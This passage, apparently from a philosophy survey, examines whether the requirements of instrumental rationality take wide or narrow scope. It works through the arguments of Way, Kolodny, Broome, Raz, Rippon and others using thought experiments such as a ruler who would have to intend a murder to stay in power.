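Way mentions two accounts of what makes one attitude a proper basis for another, without choosing between them. On one account, proper basing preserves correctness, much as a valid argument preserves truth. He assumes that a belief is correct only if it is true, and that an intention is correct if the agent ought to do what she intends. If the student ought to pass, and will pass only if she intends to study, then presumably she ought to study, so basing the intention to study on her end and her belief preserves correctness. But she might be right both that she isn't going to study and that she can't pass without studying. If she dropped the second belief because of the first, she would be giving up one true belief on the basis of another.

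On the other account, a belief is a proper basis for dropping an attitude only if what one believes would, if true, be a reason against that attitude. The fact that the student isn't going to study is no evidence that she could pass without studying, so her wishful thinking is improper on this account too.

The two accounts may disagree about giving up the *end* because one won't take the means. If the student ought to pass, she loses a correct intention when she gives up on passing, however sure she is that she won't study, so giving up is a mistake on the correctness account. But if she won't study and so will fail, getting up early and crossing town for the test would be pointless, which seems to be some reason to stop intending to pass. On the reasons account, she may therefore have a proper basis for giving up.

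It probably matters why the agent won't take the means. The ruler may think that power would require a murder and isn't worth one, which is an excellent reason to give up his end. The student is only predicting that she will be lazy. The charge that it is irresolute to give up an end because one won't take the means therefore applies much better to her than to him.

Schroeder foresaw that wide-scopers might add further rules and objected that the wide-scope view would then collapse into the narrow one. If one rule forbids the student from changing her belief and another forbids her from changing her end, she can satisfy the wide-scope principle only by intending to study. Rationality then seems to require her to intend to study, which is the narrow-scope conclusion.

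The added rules Way has in mind forbid her only from changing her attitudes on bad grounds. She can drop the belief because she finds last year's paper and can answer every question, or drop the end because she has decided to leave the course. In either case she complies with every rule without intending to study, so no requirement to study follows. This would be a serious problem if the rules forbade her to change her attitudes at all.

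The wide-scope principle is still needed, because an agent can be incoherent even if none of her attitudes is badly based. The student may have good grounds for wanting a degree, intend to pass because of them, and have learned from her teacher that nobody passes without studying. If she does not intend to study, she is incoherent, although each attitude she has is well based. Way takes the distinctive claim of the wide-scope view to be that a combination of attitudes can be irrational when no attitude in it is irrational by itself.

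### Kolodny on reasoning from one attitude to another

Kolodny agrees that coherence isn't all there is to rationality. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), he imagines a bolt of lightning that knocks one of two inconsistent beliefs out of his head. His beliefs no longer conflict, but he hasn't responded rationally to the conflict, as he would have by revising a belief in light of the evidence. But he thinks that what rationality requires is closely connected to how an agent could reason, and that this connection rules out wide-scope requirements of the usual kind.

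His argument, which Way sets out, begins with requirements to drop one or other of two conflicting attitudes:

1. Rationality requires someone to drop either A or B only if she could rationally resolve the conflict by dropping A and could also rationally resolve it by dropping B.
2. To resolve a conflict rationally, one must reason, which means forming, keeping or dropping attitudes on the basis of the contents of other attitudes.
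3. The conflict is irrational whatever else the agent thinks, so she must be able to do this reasoning from the conflicting attitudes themselves.
4. So rationality requires someone to drop either A or B only if she could reason from A to dropping B, and from B to dropping A.

Two contradictory beliefs might pass this test, because the content of each counts against the other. But means-end incoherence involves the absence of an attitude. The student can reason from her end and her belief to the means: she is going to pass, she will pass only if she intends to study, so she will study. To reason to giving up the end instead, she would have to start from her not intending to study, but an intention she doesn't have has no content to reason from.

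She could start from the *belief* that she doesn't intend to study. But she can be incoherent without that belief, and step 3 limits her to reasoning from the attitudes that make her incoherent. If so, she can reason only from the end to the means, and Kolodny concludes that the requirement goes in that direction too.

Way rejects step 1. Suppose the student knows, rather than merely believes, that she has to study. She couldn't rationally drop the belief, but it would be odd if that showed that nothing was wrong with the combination. Rationally holding an attitude can't require that one could also rationally drop it. A jury can see that two witnesses contradict each other even if one is so reliable that disbelieving her would be absurd. The wide-scope principle is likewise a claim about which attitudes conflict, and people who accept it can disagree about which attitude should go.

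This reply commits Way to something that sounds like narrow scope. If the student's end and belief are both rational, and she could not rationally drop either, then her only rational option is to intend to study. Way accepts that rationality requires this of her, as it sometimes requires other particular attitudes, and a requirement to study is far less troubling than a requirement to plan a murder. But most ends are more optional than hers; someone who intends to go to Alaska, for example, can usually decide to stay at home.

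In *The Requirements of Rationality*, Hussain (2007) defends a more intuitive account of how requirements figure in reasoning, and argues that neither Kolodny's view nor Broome's is consistent with it. As Way notes, Hussain also finds difficulties in the idea of reasoning from the *content* of an attitude. The argument doesn't need that idea, only the weaker claim that reasoning can't start from the lack of an attitude.

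Kolodny also argues from what requirements are for. A state requirement concerns which attitudes someone holds together at one time, while a process requirement concerns how she should form, keep or drop attitudes from then on. Kolodny doubts that state requirements can guide anyone, because telling the student that her attitudes don't fit together doesn't tell her to do anything about them. A process requirement could serve as advice.

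If the requirements do concern processes, the wide-scope principle needs restating, and there are two ways to do this. Adapting the versions that Way discusses for akrasia, one could say that an agent who is means-end incoherent must do one of the following:

- **With bases:** form the intention to take the means because of her end and her belief, or give up the end or the belief because she lacks that intention.
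- **Without bases:** form the intention to take the means, or give up the end, or give up the belief.

If Kolodny is right about reasoning, nobody can reason from the lack of an intention, which is a problem for the version with bases. The version without bases isn't about reasoning, and Way thinks wide-scopers should choose it.

He also has an independent argument for this choice. Suppose the incoherent student opens the textbook, finds the subject fascinating, and decides to study for that reason. According to the version with bases, she has failed to do what rationality requires, since she didn't form the intention because of the test, yet it is hard to see what she has done wrong. Kolodny objects that the version without bases allows people to escape incoherence in any way they like. Additional rules about basing would prevent this, and the case of the wishful thinker has already shown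 that there must be such rules.

Way's reply seems to succeed, but it leaves the wide-scoper with little advice to give, because the student learns only that she must change something. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one expected a requirement of coherence to settle. The student can use her evidence to decide whether to keep the belief, and her reasons for taking the course to decide whether to keep the end.

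### Conflicting requirements

In *Wide or narrow scope?* (2007), Broome responded to Kolodny's defence of narrow scope. Part of his case was that narrow-scope requirements can conflict. One can construct a conflict by giving the ruler a conscience. He intends to stay in power (E) and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival (M), but he also believes that he ought not to kill anyone. Let O stand for "he ought". Two narrow-scope requirements now apply to him, the second of them a requirement against akrasia:

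[I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M))] → R(I(M))

B(O(¬M)) → R(¬I(M))

The conditions of both are true, so by modus ponens we get R(I(M)) and R(¬I(M)). Rationality requires him to intend the killing and also requires him not to intend it. The corresponding wide-scope requirements are these:

R¬(I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M)) ∧ ¬I(M))

R¬(B(O(¬M)) ∧ I(M))

The ruler can satisfy both by abdicating and not intending to kill anyone. What he can't do is satisfy both while keeping his end and his two beliefs. If he then intends the killing, he violates the requirement against akrasia, and if he doesn't, he violates the means-end requirement. So if rationality requires whatever follows from the things it requires, there is a further requirement:

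R¬(I(E) ∧ B(E → I(M)) ∧ B(O(¬M)))

This seems right. If someone intends to stay in power, thinks he must intend a murder to do so, and thinks murder is wrong, he already has to rethink something, whatever he decides about the murder.

The wide-scope view seems to handle the case much better, but we can test this by comparing what happens to the ruler on each view if we treat all the requirements as state requirements.

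| The ruler's attitudes | Narrow-scope | Wide-scope |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his end and both beliefs, and intends to kill | Violates the requirement against akrasia | Violates the requirement against akrasia |
| Keeps his end and both beliefs, and does not intend to kill | Violates the means-end requirement | Violates the means-end requirement |
| Gives up power, keeps both beliefs, and does not intend to kill | Violates nothing; the means-end requirement no longer applies | Satisfies both requirements |

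The ruler is at fault in the same cases on both views. Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, concluded more generally that if the requirements govern states, the debate over scope is "sterile". The difference between wide and narrow scope is then only as important as the difference between satisfying a requirement and not violating it, and Kolodny thinks Broome's conflicts support this. In this example, saying that the narrow-scope requirements conflict means only that nobody could hold those three attitudes without violating some requirement, which wide-scopers also say.

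Kolodny suggests that the debate seemed important because people were implicitly thinking about process requirements, where scope does matter. On the narrow-scope view, a ruler who has all three attitudes at noon must then form the intention to kill, because of his end and his belief about the means, but must also refrain from forming it, because of his conscience. He violates one of these requirements whether or not he forms the intention, and neither covers abdicating, which is what he should do. A wide-scope process requirement allows him to abdicate, which removes the conflict with his conscience.

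Kolodny recognizes that Broome's observations can be used to argue against narrow-scope process requirements, but he thinks the argument can be answered. One possible answer compares the ruler to a man who has promised the same evening to two friends. The man faces conflicting demands only because of what he did earlier, but both demands are still real. The comparison is reasonable, but Kolodny objected to state requirements because they give no guidance, and two opposing process requirements give the ruler none either.

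A narrow-scoper could instead say that conscience takes priority, so that the means-end requirement doesn't apply when the agent believes he ought not to take the means. The ruler must then not intend the killing, but he still intends to stay in power and believes he can't do so without an intention he is not going to form. Resolving this would take a further requirement to give up an end if one believes one ought not to take the means. That requirement would be sensible and could have narrow scope, but wide-scopers don't need to add it, since abdicating already complies with both of their requirements. Broome's side therefore seems to have the better position on conflict between process requirements.

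It is also unclear whether there are any process requirements. According to Julian Fink, a major source of disagreement is whether rationality requires us to be in certain states or to undergo certain processes. Schneider (2021) responds to Fink's argument about two people, Jack and Jim, who may seem to differ because Jack undergoes a process. Schneider argues that if the process has already given Jack new attitudes, state requirements can explain any normative difference between him and Jim. If it hasn't yet changed his attitudes, Schneider thinks it implausible to give him extra credit. Some people will want to give a little credit to a student who is halfway through working out that she had better study. But it is debatable whether that credit has to come from a requirement, since we also praise people for efforts they weren't required to make.

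### Leaving a requirement and complying with it

Nothing so far answers the complaint about ends. Suppose the ruler abdicates because he isn't willing to commit murder. Everyone agrees that this is admirable, and no rule about basing should condemn it. The objection is that when he abdicates, the requirement to take the means to his end stops applying to him, so he hasn't complied with it.

Intuitions about this are not very firm. Suppose a man who keeps an unlicensed dog gives it to a cousin outside the town. If the town's by-law forbids keeping an unlicensed dog, he now complies with it. If the by-law requires anyone who keeps a dog to get a licence, it is more natural to say that it no longer applies to him. Under either by-law, he is no longer doing anything the town could fine him for. Whether he "complies" depends on how the by-law is worded, and nobody would choose between the two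 wordings by consulting their intuitions about the word "complies".

Wide-scopers have tried to use the same case against narrow-scopers. Way, following Brunero, describes someone who gives up an irrational end and never forms the intention to take the means. It is implausible that she has failed to do something rationality required of her, but the narrow-scope view seems to imply this, since on that view she was required to form the intention. The argument doesn't depend on the claim that anyone ought to be rational, or has any reason to be, so narrow-scopers can't answer it by distinguishing rationality from reasons.

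In *Violating Requirements, Exiting from Requirements, and the Scope of Rationality* (2011), Errol Lord replied to Brunero that an agent exits from a narrow-scope requirement when its condition stops being true, and that exiting from a requirement does not violate it. On this reply, the ruler violates nothing by abdicating. He was violating the means-end requirement while he was incoherent, but wide-scopers think so too.

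Lord's distinction answers Brunero's argument as I have just stated it, but a related difficulty remains. Way points out that if an end is plainly crazy, or a belief about the means is a product of wishful thinking, the intention to take the means will itself be irrational. Yet the narrow-scope view implies that, until the ruler abdicates, rationality requires him to form that intention. The possibility of exit doesn't make this easier to believe. It is strange to say that rationality requires a man who plans to cross the Atlantic in a bathtub to intend to buy one, even if he could escape the requirement by giving up the plan.

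In *The Real Symmetry Problem(s) for Wide-Scope Accounts of Rationality* (2014), Lord accepts that wide-scopers have plausible replies to the usual symmetry objections, but argues that a better version of the objection remains. One reason to think so is that an agent who drops an end may be escaping the requirement rather than complying with it. Basing rules can explain why it is bad to drop an end for a bad reason, but not why dropping it for a *good* reason should count as complying. Similarly, a ruler who abdicates for good reasons may still seem to be escaping the requirements on rulers.

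The replies about basing don't answer this objection, but it does limited harm to the wide-scope view. An agent with no ends satisfies every wide-scope means-end requirement, and nobody thinks she deserves credit for this. If the requirement is that easy to satisfy, wide-scopers can readily agree that someone who gives up an end has merely stopped violating it. Agreeing to this doesn't change who counts as irrational. But the objection again highlights the direction from end to means, which the wide-scope formula doesn't preserve.

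Basing rules can supply some of this direction, since an end and a belief are a proper basis for intending the means, while the lack of an intention is not a basis for anything. Sam Shpall's *Wide and Narrow Scope* (2013) instead supplies it by keeping the requirements wide and adding a separate relation of rational commitment, which has narrow scope and is weaker than a requirement. On this proposal, the ruler's end and belief commit him to intending the killing but do not rationally require him to. The commitment lasts as long as he has both attitudes, and he can end it by abdicating.

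## Whether a wide-scope requirement creates reasons to take bad means

The wide-scope principle lets the ruler become coherent either by giving up power or by intending to kill his rival. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) argues that this brings back the bootstrapping problem. Raz thinks that if the ruler has a reason to comply with the requirement, he has a reason to comply in each of the ways open to him, including by intending the murder.

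### Raz's argument

Raz agrees with wide-scopers that adopting an end doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to take the means. A man who makes it his end to kill an innocent person has no reason at all to buy poison. But Raz doesn't think that wide-scopers are entitled to say this. His own version of the argument leaves out the agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the ruler, and it then goes roughly like this:

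1. The ruler has a reason to be such that, if he intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, then he intends to kill his rival.
2. So he has a reason to do one of three things: give up his end, give up his belief, or intend to kill his rival.
3. If someone has a reason to do one or another of several things, he has a reason to do each of them, though no reason to do more than one.
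4. So the ruler has a reason to intend to kill his rival.

The wide-scope principle concerns only what rationality requires. Line 1 adds that there is a reason to do what rationality requires. A wide-scoper who doubts this can reject the argument at line 1, but many people were attracted to the wide-scope view because it seemed to let them say that we have reason to be coherent without implying that murderers have a reason to kill.

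Raz bases line 3 on the idea that a reason supports whatever would count as conforming to it. If the ruler intended the killing, he would conform to his reason to be coherent, so that reason supports intending the killing. It also supports abdicating. Once he does either, he conforms, and his reason to do the other lapses.

Raz accepts that nothing similar holds for "ought". In his view, saying that someone ought to do something means roughly that he has an undefeated reason to do it, one that no competing reason outweighs. The reason to be coherent may support killing and abdicating equally, but the wrongness of murder counts only against killing, so it doesn't follow that the ruler ought to intend the killing. Raz thinks the weaker conclusion is bad enough, because the ruler had no reason to intend the killing until he adopted his end, and now he has one. A wide-scoper could insist that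 the reason is not, strictly speaking, the intention itself, but Raz regards this as hair-splitting.

Line 3 avoids absurd results only if we restrict what counts as a reason to do one thing or another. Suppose you have a reason to water your plants. If it followed that you have a reason to water your plants or set fire to your house, line 3 would give you a reason to set fire to your house. Raz therefore denies that a reason to do one thing is automatically a reason to do either that thing or something else. Schroeder thinks this is a small concession. Anyone who waters the plants also "waters the plants or sets fire to the house", but that is a consequence of watering the plants, not a way of watering them.

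### The facilitative principle and Raz's own account

If having an end gives us no reason to take the means, we need another explanation of why people have reasons to buy tickets and fill cars with petrol. Raz offers the facilitative principle: when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the alternative plans open to us that would facilitate doing it. Someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive there, a reason to take the train, and a reason to ask a friend for a lift.

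These reasons don't depend on what anyone's ends are. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has not made feeding her two-year-old one of her ends. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would be very odd if she had no reason to buy food.

The principle applies only if the plan is feasible and has a reasonable chance of working. If you have a reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today, you have a reason to buy a plane ticket, but not if a strike has grounded flights. The reason for the action must also be undefeated. Suppose three films are worth seeing, you have time for only one, and the first two are equally good and better than the third. You have a reason to buy a ticket for the first and a reason to buy one for the second, but no reason to buy one for the third, although it is still a good film.

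Raz notes that line 3 is not an application of the facilitative principle, which concerns steps that help someone to act, as buying a ticket helps someone get to Oxford. Intending the killing would itself be complying with the ruler's reason to be coherent, not a step that helps him comply. The distinction matters because the facilitative principle applies only to undefeated reasons, and nothing in line 1 implies that the reason to be coherent is undefeated. But Raz supports both principles with the same general idea, stated in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), that people have reason to do what will bring them into conformity with the reasons that apply to them.

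Raz still has to explain what is wrong with someone who doesn't pursue her ends. He describes a woman who has resolved to buy a particular car and knows she must make an offer to get it. Someone asks when she will make the offer, and she says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not she should buy the car. Following Bratman, Raz says the fault is in how she is functioning, not in her ignoring a reason. Rational agents have capacities for recognizing reasons, reaching conclusions and sticking to them, and hers have failed here. Their failure may lead to a better result by luck, as when a would-be murderer never gets around to buying the poison.

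Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth because he thinks no special standards govern taking the means to one's ends. Suppose a teacher believes he ought to care about how well he teaches, but can't bring himself to. He is weak-willed about adopting an end. A second teacher does care, and believes he has to comment on his students' essays to teach them well, but doesn't comment on them. He is weak-willed about taking the means. Raz thinks both teachers fall short of the same standard, and that the same is true of people who dither over ends and people who dither over means.

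Schroeder objects that this account brings back the reasons Raz wants to avoid. If there is any reason to function properly, then there is a reason to take the means or give up the end, since that is part of functioning properly. By Raz's own principles, there would then be a reason to take the means. Raz replies that a capacity can be valuable even if not every use of it is. It is good to be able to play chess, but there may be no value in playing a particular game, even in playing it well. Raz also thinks that Schroeder misdescribes how agents reason. If John needs milk for his baby and can get it only at the shop, his reason to go is that he will get milk there. It would be odd to think that he also has a reason to go because going would save him from being irrational.

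This is a reasonable defence, but wide-scopers can use it too. They can say that we have reason to be generally coherent people, but deny that the ruler has a reason to be coherent about this particular end. They would then reject line 1 and keep the wide-scope requirement. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees with Raz that we plausibly have reason to be rational agents, and that it doesn't follow that we have reason to satisfy each requirement on each occasion. He thinks it's an open question whether we do. Raz's argument would settle the question, because it implies that bootstrapping would follow if we always had such reasons. So Broome tries to show that the argument is invalid.

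### Killing yourself to avoid hunger

Broome gives a counterexample to the principle that a reason to achieve something is a reason for each way of achieving it. Suppose you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could eat the lunch in front of you, or you could kill yourself. The principle implies that you have a reason to kill yourself, but Broome thinks you plainly have none. Even if your reason to stay alive were very slight, the fact that death would prevent hunger would not count against it at all.

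If he is right, someone can have a reason to do one of two things and a reason to do the first, but no reason to do the second. The ruler could then have a reason to become coherent and a reason to do so by abdicating, but no reason to do so by intending a murder.

Raz mentions the complaint that a dead person doesn't count as "not feeling hungry", since only the living can be in that condition. He doesn't rely on it, because other examples easily avoid the problem, such as killing your aunt to get the bus fare home. He instead accepts that you have a reason to kill yourself. Usually, whether there is a reason for an action doesn't depend on whether there are reasons against it. So pointing out that suicide would be terrible, or that lunch would work better, doesn't show that you have no reason to kill yourself.

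Raz also asks us to imagine that your only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening. The flower pleases passers-by but will die within two days anyway. He doubts it is still clear that you have no reason at all to kill yourself to avoid feeling hungry. Perhaps it is less clear, but a life with nothing of value except one evening's watering is hard to imagine, and most people's intuitions about it are probably unreliable. Broome's original case doesn't require us to imagine anything so strange.

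### Rippon's defence

Rippon wants to keep line 1. He thinks each of us has a reason to be such that, if we intend an end, we take the known, necessary means to it. He calls this a wide-scope reason and says it comes from the fact that something is a means to the end. He thinks we need such reasons to explain the difference between clever and obtuse people. A clever person with worthless ends pursues them effectively, while an obtuse person with the same ends does not. The clever person seems more rational, and Rippon can say this is because only the obtuse person goes against a wide-scope reason. If our only instrumental reasons were reasons to take the means to *good* ends, as the facilitative principle suggests, the clever person would be no better at following her reasons than the obtuse one.

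He traces line 3 and the facilitative principle to a more general principle, which he calls Liberal Transmission. It holds that a reason to bring something about gives you a reason for each of the ways in which you could bring it about, though no reason to combine them. He gives several counterexamples to it:

- You may have a reason to tell a joke at dinner, but no reason to tell a racist one.
- You may have a reason to go to a party and have a drink, but no reason to go and have a drink of petrol.
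- You may have a reason to get some money to buy a lottery ticket, but no reason to get it by selling the lottery ticket you already have.

Another of Rippon's examples concerns line 3 directly. If everyone has a reason to speak the language of whatever country they are in, then a man in England has a reason to be such that, if he is in France, he speaks French. Put as a disjunction, this is a reason either not to be in France or to speak French. By line 3, it follows, absurdly, both that he has a reason to speak French while he is in England and that he has a reason to stay out of France.

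The steps from line 1 to line 4 of Raz's argument never use the fact that the ruler intends to stay in power, as Broome also noticed. If those steps are valid, everyone seems to have reasons to take the means to all possible ends, including ends they have never considered. Rippon calls this the All Possible Ends Problem and thinks it shows that the argument is flawed.

Raz says that once someone has complied with a reason in one way, the reason to comply in another way lapses, and this gives him a possible reply. The man in England is already outside France, so he conforms to his reason and has no reason to speak French. Likewise, people who don't want power already conform to the ruler's requirement. The reason to kill would then arise only for people who have the end and are not taking the means.

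Rippon denies that the reason lapses. He imagines having good reason to look after his teeth but giving up that end out of an irrational fear of the dentist. He would still have a reason to visit the dentist, as he says, but it plausibly comes from his good reason to look after his teeth and the fact that doing so requires a visit. The case doesn't show that a reason of coherence, the only kind the ruler had, would survive giving up the end. The example about France is therefore less damaging to Raz than the examples of the joke and the petrol, where the person has not yet done what he has reason to do.

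Rippon's best argument explains why line 3 is tempting although it is false. If the instructions for a ready meal are to microwave it for 4 minutes or bake it for 30, you can reasonably conclude that you have a reason to microwave it and a reason to bake it, though not to do both. If your host says that you can have milk or lemon in your tea, you can conclude that you may have milk and that you may have lemon. Linguists call this the problem of free choice permission. In these sentences "or" is much closer in meaning to "and" than to the logician's ∨, which requires only that at least one side be true.

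This creates a dilemma for Raz's argument. If "or" in line 2 has its ordinary conjunctive meaning, line 3 is trivial, because line 2 already includes a reason to intend the killing. But then line 2 doesn't follow from line 1, which only gave the ruler a reason to avoid a certain combination of attitudes. If "or" means ∨, line 2 does follow from line 1, but there is no reason to accept line 3. It is necessary that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow, but neither outcome is necessary. Rippon thinks that one can similarly have a reason to make a disjunction true but no reason to make either side true in particular.

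So the ruler's reason to be coherent need not be a reason to kill, or even a reason to abdicate. He should abdicate because murder is wrong. When the end is good, Rippon thinks the reason for it combines with the wide-scope reason to support the means. He uses this to explain the reason to visit the dentist without relying on Raz's facilitative principle.

### The man who always gives up

Rippon uses the same idea against Kolodny, who thinks that only process requirements can guide anyone. Put in terms of reasons, a wide-scope process principle would seem to be that you have a reason to avoid or leave, *in whatever way you like*, the state of intending an end without taking the means. This looks too permissive. A man who drops each end as soon as he learns what achieving it would require follows the principle perfectly, but he is not a good example of instrumental rationality.

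Rippon deletes the words "in whatever way you like". The man has a reason to leave the incoherent state, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to leave it by dropping his end, because a reason to do something isn't a reason to do it in every possible way. You can have a reason to go to London without having a reason to crawl there. The man presumably had good reason to intend some of the ends he dropped. Those reasons, together with his wide-scope reason, supported taking the means, and he ignored them.

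This works well for ends that matter, such as healthy teeth, but is less convincing if the man's ends are all optional. Suppose he plans one holiday after another and drops each plan when it is time to book. He could reasonably have stayed at home each time, so it is hard to find an occasion when he went against his reasons. Raz can more easily explain what is wrong with him. He thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with changing course, but that a tendency to do so every other day shows indecisiveness or a lack of purpose, which makes someone a less effective agent.

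### Reasons too weak to mention

Raz's reply to Broome depends on Schroeder's suggestion that very weak reasons sound like no reasons at all. Schroeder used the example of a reason to eat your car. If you have a reason to kill yourself to avoid feeling hungry, other reasons outweigh it so heavily that mentioning it would be misleading. The same could be true of reasons to tell racist jokes or to drink petrol.

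Rippon prefers to take our intuitions about these cases at face value. He also thinks that appealing to very weak reasons makes cleverness hard to explain. A clever person pursuing a bizarre end can seem, in one way, just as rational as someone pursuing a good end, which is puzzling if the reasons she follows so well are too weak to matter.

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020) give the most detailed criticism in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*. They first improve Liberal Transmission by restricting it to final reasons, which are roughly reasons that don't derive from an action's being a means to something else. Without this restriction, a reason to make your friend happy yields a reason to buy him a present, then a reason to steal money from him to pay for it, and then a reason to kill him to get the money. The restricted principle avoids this result because killing your friend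 is not a means to making him happy. It also seems to avoid Rippon's lottery ticket problem, since selling one ticket to buy another doesn't serve your final reason for wanting one.

The restricted principle still implies that we have too many reasons. Suppose a president with a mild headache could stop it either by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would immediately kill her and hundreds of thousands of others. We plausibly have final reason to avoid pain, so the principle gives her a reason to launch the missile. It also implies that if you have promised a friend a surprise for his birthday, you have a reason to cut off your hand and give it to him.

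One could reply that the president only had a reason to avoid pain in ways that don't impose unnecessary burdens on herself or others. Kiesewetter and Gertken think this reply is ad hoc. To avoid every counterexample, each final reason would have to include a clause excluding all ineffective, inefficient and otherwise objectionable means, and we don't ordinarily think of our reasons as being that complicated.

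They give two arguments against the claim that the president's reason is merely too weak to mention. First, people often mention a reason even when a competing reason is much stronger. If you can save either a thousand valuable paintings or one, your reason to save the thousand is much stronger, but it doesn't sound odd to say that you have a reason to save the one. Second, even if we say explicitly that we are asking about all reasons, however weak, the headache still doesn't seem to give the president a reason to launch the missile.

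The first argument shows at most that a reason can be heavily outweighed without sounding non-existent. The reason to save one painting is fairly strong in itself, and Schroeder could say that only reasons that are no use in deliberation sound non-existent. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that their opponents must explain what this means. The second argument is stronger because it tests Schroeder's theory directly. But Schroeder ran much the same test with the car and reported that the claim sounded somewhat more reasonable once he had explained how weak the reason was. He never predicted that it would stop sounding odd altogether. Kiesewetter and Gertken claim only to have shown that Liberal Transmission has a considerable drawback, not to have refuted it.

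Even if the weak-reasons reply succeeds, it doesn't help Raz against wide-scopers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could likewise say that the ruler has a reason to intend to kill his rival, but that the reasons against it are so much stronger that it sounds false to say so. If we can accept that you have a reason to kill yourself to avoid feeling hungry, it is hard to see why we couldn't accept this too. So either line 3 is false and Raz's argument fails, or line 3 is true and the argument's conclusion is much less embarrassing than it seemed.

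This reply would still have drawbacks for wide-scopers. Avoiding hunger for an afternoon matters little, so any reason it gives you to kill yourself will be tiny. But if coherence is important, the ruler's reason to intend the killing might be quite strong, and then wide-scopers could call it outweighed but not too weak to notice. They could also no longer reject the weaker narrow-scope principle, on which an end gives one *a* reason to take the means, by arguing that the ruler has no reason to kill. They could still use Way's objection that merely ignoring some reason need not be irrational.

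### Less liberal principles

It would be simpler for wide-scopers to reject Liberal Transmission, but they then need another explanation of why we have reasons to take means that are not strictly necessary. Kiesewetter and Gertken propose four principles:

- *Necessary Means Transmission*: if you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to take any necessary means to it.
- *Best Means Transmission*: if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever is a necessary part of every optimal sufficient means to it.
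- *Optimal Means Transmission*: if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever is a necessary part of at least one optimal sufficient means to it.
- *Generic Instrumental Reason*: if you have a final reason to do something, you have a reason to take means to doing it.

They don't define "optimal", but they think a good means is effective, doesn't waste the agent's resources, and fits well with the agent's other final reasons. Taking a pill, unlike launching a missile, is presumably an optimal way to stop a headache.

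Generic Instrumental Reason gives the president a reason to take *some* means of stopping her headache, but not a reason to take each one. She would also have a reason to launch the missile if a reason to do something were a reason for each way of doing it, but the principle's proponents reject that assumption.

Defenders of Liberal Transmission could object that we often have some reason to take a means that is far from optimal. Suppose you can reach someone stranded on an island by boat in a few minutes or by swimming for several exhausting hours. You surely have more reason to swim than to do nothing, which seems to imply that you have *some* reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that "more reason" is ambiguous. It can mean that the reasons for one act are stronger than the reasons for another, but it more often means that one act is preferable given all the reasons for and against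 both. In the second sense, you have more reason to touch your nose than to kill an innocent person, even if you have no reason to touch your nose. Likewise, swimming is preferable to doing nothing because you have a strong reason not to leave the person there, even if you have no reason to swim in particular.

Someone who does swim to the island also acts for a reason, but it need not be a reason to swim. She can act on her reason to take some means to the rescue, since swimming is one such means. Kiesewetter and Gertken compare her to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass has decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, but no decisive reason to eat the left pile or the right one. It could still sensibly have eaten the left one, because that was a way of doing what it had decisive reason to do.

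These principles let wide-scopers say that even if the ruler has a final reason to be coherent, it gives him no reason to intend a murder. It gives him a reason to do something that will make him coherent. Intending a murder would do so, but it is not an optimal way of becoming coherent, since he could abdicate instead. Studying may well be the optimal way for the student to become coherent, but it is no objection to a theory that it gives her a reason to study. If intending a murder were the only way for the ruler to become coherent, however, he would have a reason to intend it, because Kiesewetter and Gertken still hold that reasons transmit to necessary means.

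## Ends the agent cannot give up

Kiesewetter and Gertken's stricter principles still imply that a reason for an end is also a reason for any strictly necessary means to it. This isn't a problem for wide-scopers if the ruler can become coherent by abdicating, but it might be if he can't. Kieran Setiya (2007) developed this possibility into an objection, building on an idea from Greenspan (1975). In Setiya's example, a man intends to smoke, must buy cigarettes to do so, and is psychologically incapable of giving up his intention to smoke. He can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. So if he ought to be coherent, it seems that he ought to intend to buy them, even if he ought not to smoke.

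Way thinks it is at least possible to have an intention you cannot give up, and he has another case for people who find this far-fetched. In it, someone wants you to intend to smoke and has the technology to guarantee that you do, but he will intervene only if he thinks you are about to give up the intention. You can't give it up, although you may never feel any compulsion.

### The derivation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the objection to a ruler who can alter neither his intention to stay in power nor his belief about what it takes. With O for "he ought", the argument goes like this:

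1. The ruler ought to give up his end, give up his belief, or intend to kill his rival: O(¬I(E) ∨ ¬B(E → I(M)) ∨ I(M)).
2. He can't give up his end, and he can't give up his belief.
3. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what line 1 says he ought to do.
4. If someone ought to do something, he ought to take any necessary means to it.
5. So the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival: O(I(M)).
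6. But it is not the case that he ought to intend to kill his rival.

Line 1 is the wide-scope principle with "ought" in place of "rationality requires". The encyclopedia calls line 4 Ought Necessity. Line 5 is also the conclusion of the bootstrapping argument, where it followed from the narrow-scope principle.

Raz argued only for the weaker conclusion that the ruler has *a* reason to intend the killing, and he relied on a more doubtful principle, that reasons for an end are also reasons for means that are sufficient but not necessary. The corresponding principle for "ought" is plainly false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you ought to take a job in Alaska and could get there by plane or by free passage on a merchant ship. The flight costs more than you would earn, so presumably you ought not to fly.

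Dreier makes the same point about chess. A player in check must move her king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece, and it doesn't follow that she must move her king. But if two pieces are giving check at once, she can't block or capture both, so she must move her king. Removing the alternatives makes a sufficient means necessary. The same thing happens to the ruler, which is why the counterexamples to Raz's principle don't help him. Someone who could avoid hunger by eating lunch need not have any reason to avoid it by suicide, but the ruler has no such alternative.

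Line 4 is also harder to attack than a similar principle about reasons. Suppose you have a reason to improve your college's policy, but changes need unanimous approval and an old don resists every change, so you can improve the policy only by killing him. Many people would deny that you have any reason to kill him, which counts against the claim that if you have a reason to achieve an end, you always have a reason to take the necessary means. The example doesn't count against line 4, because if improving the policy requires murder, it isn't true that you *ought* to improve it.

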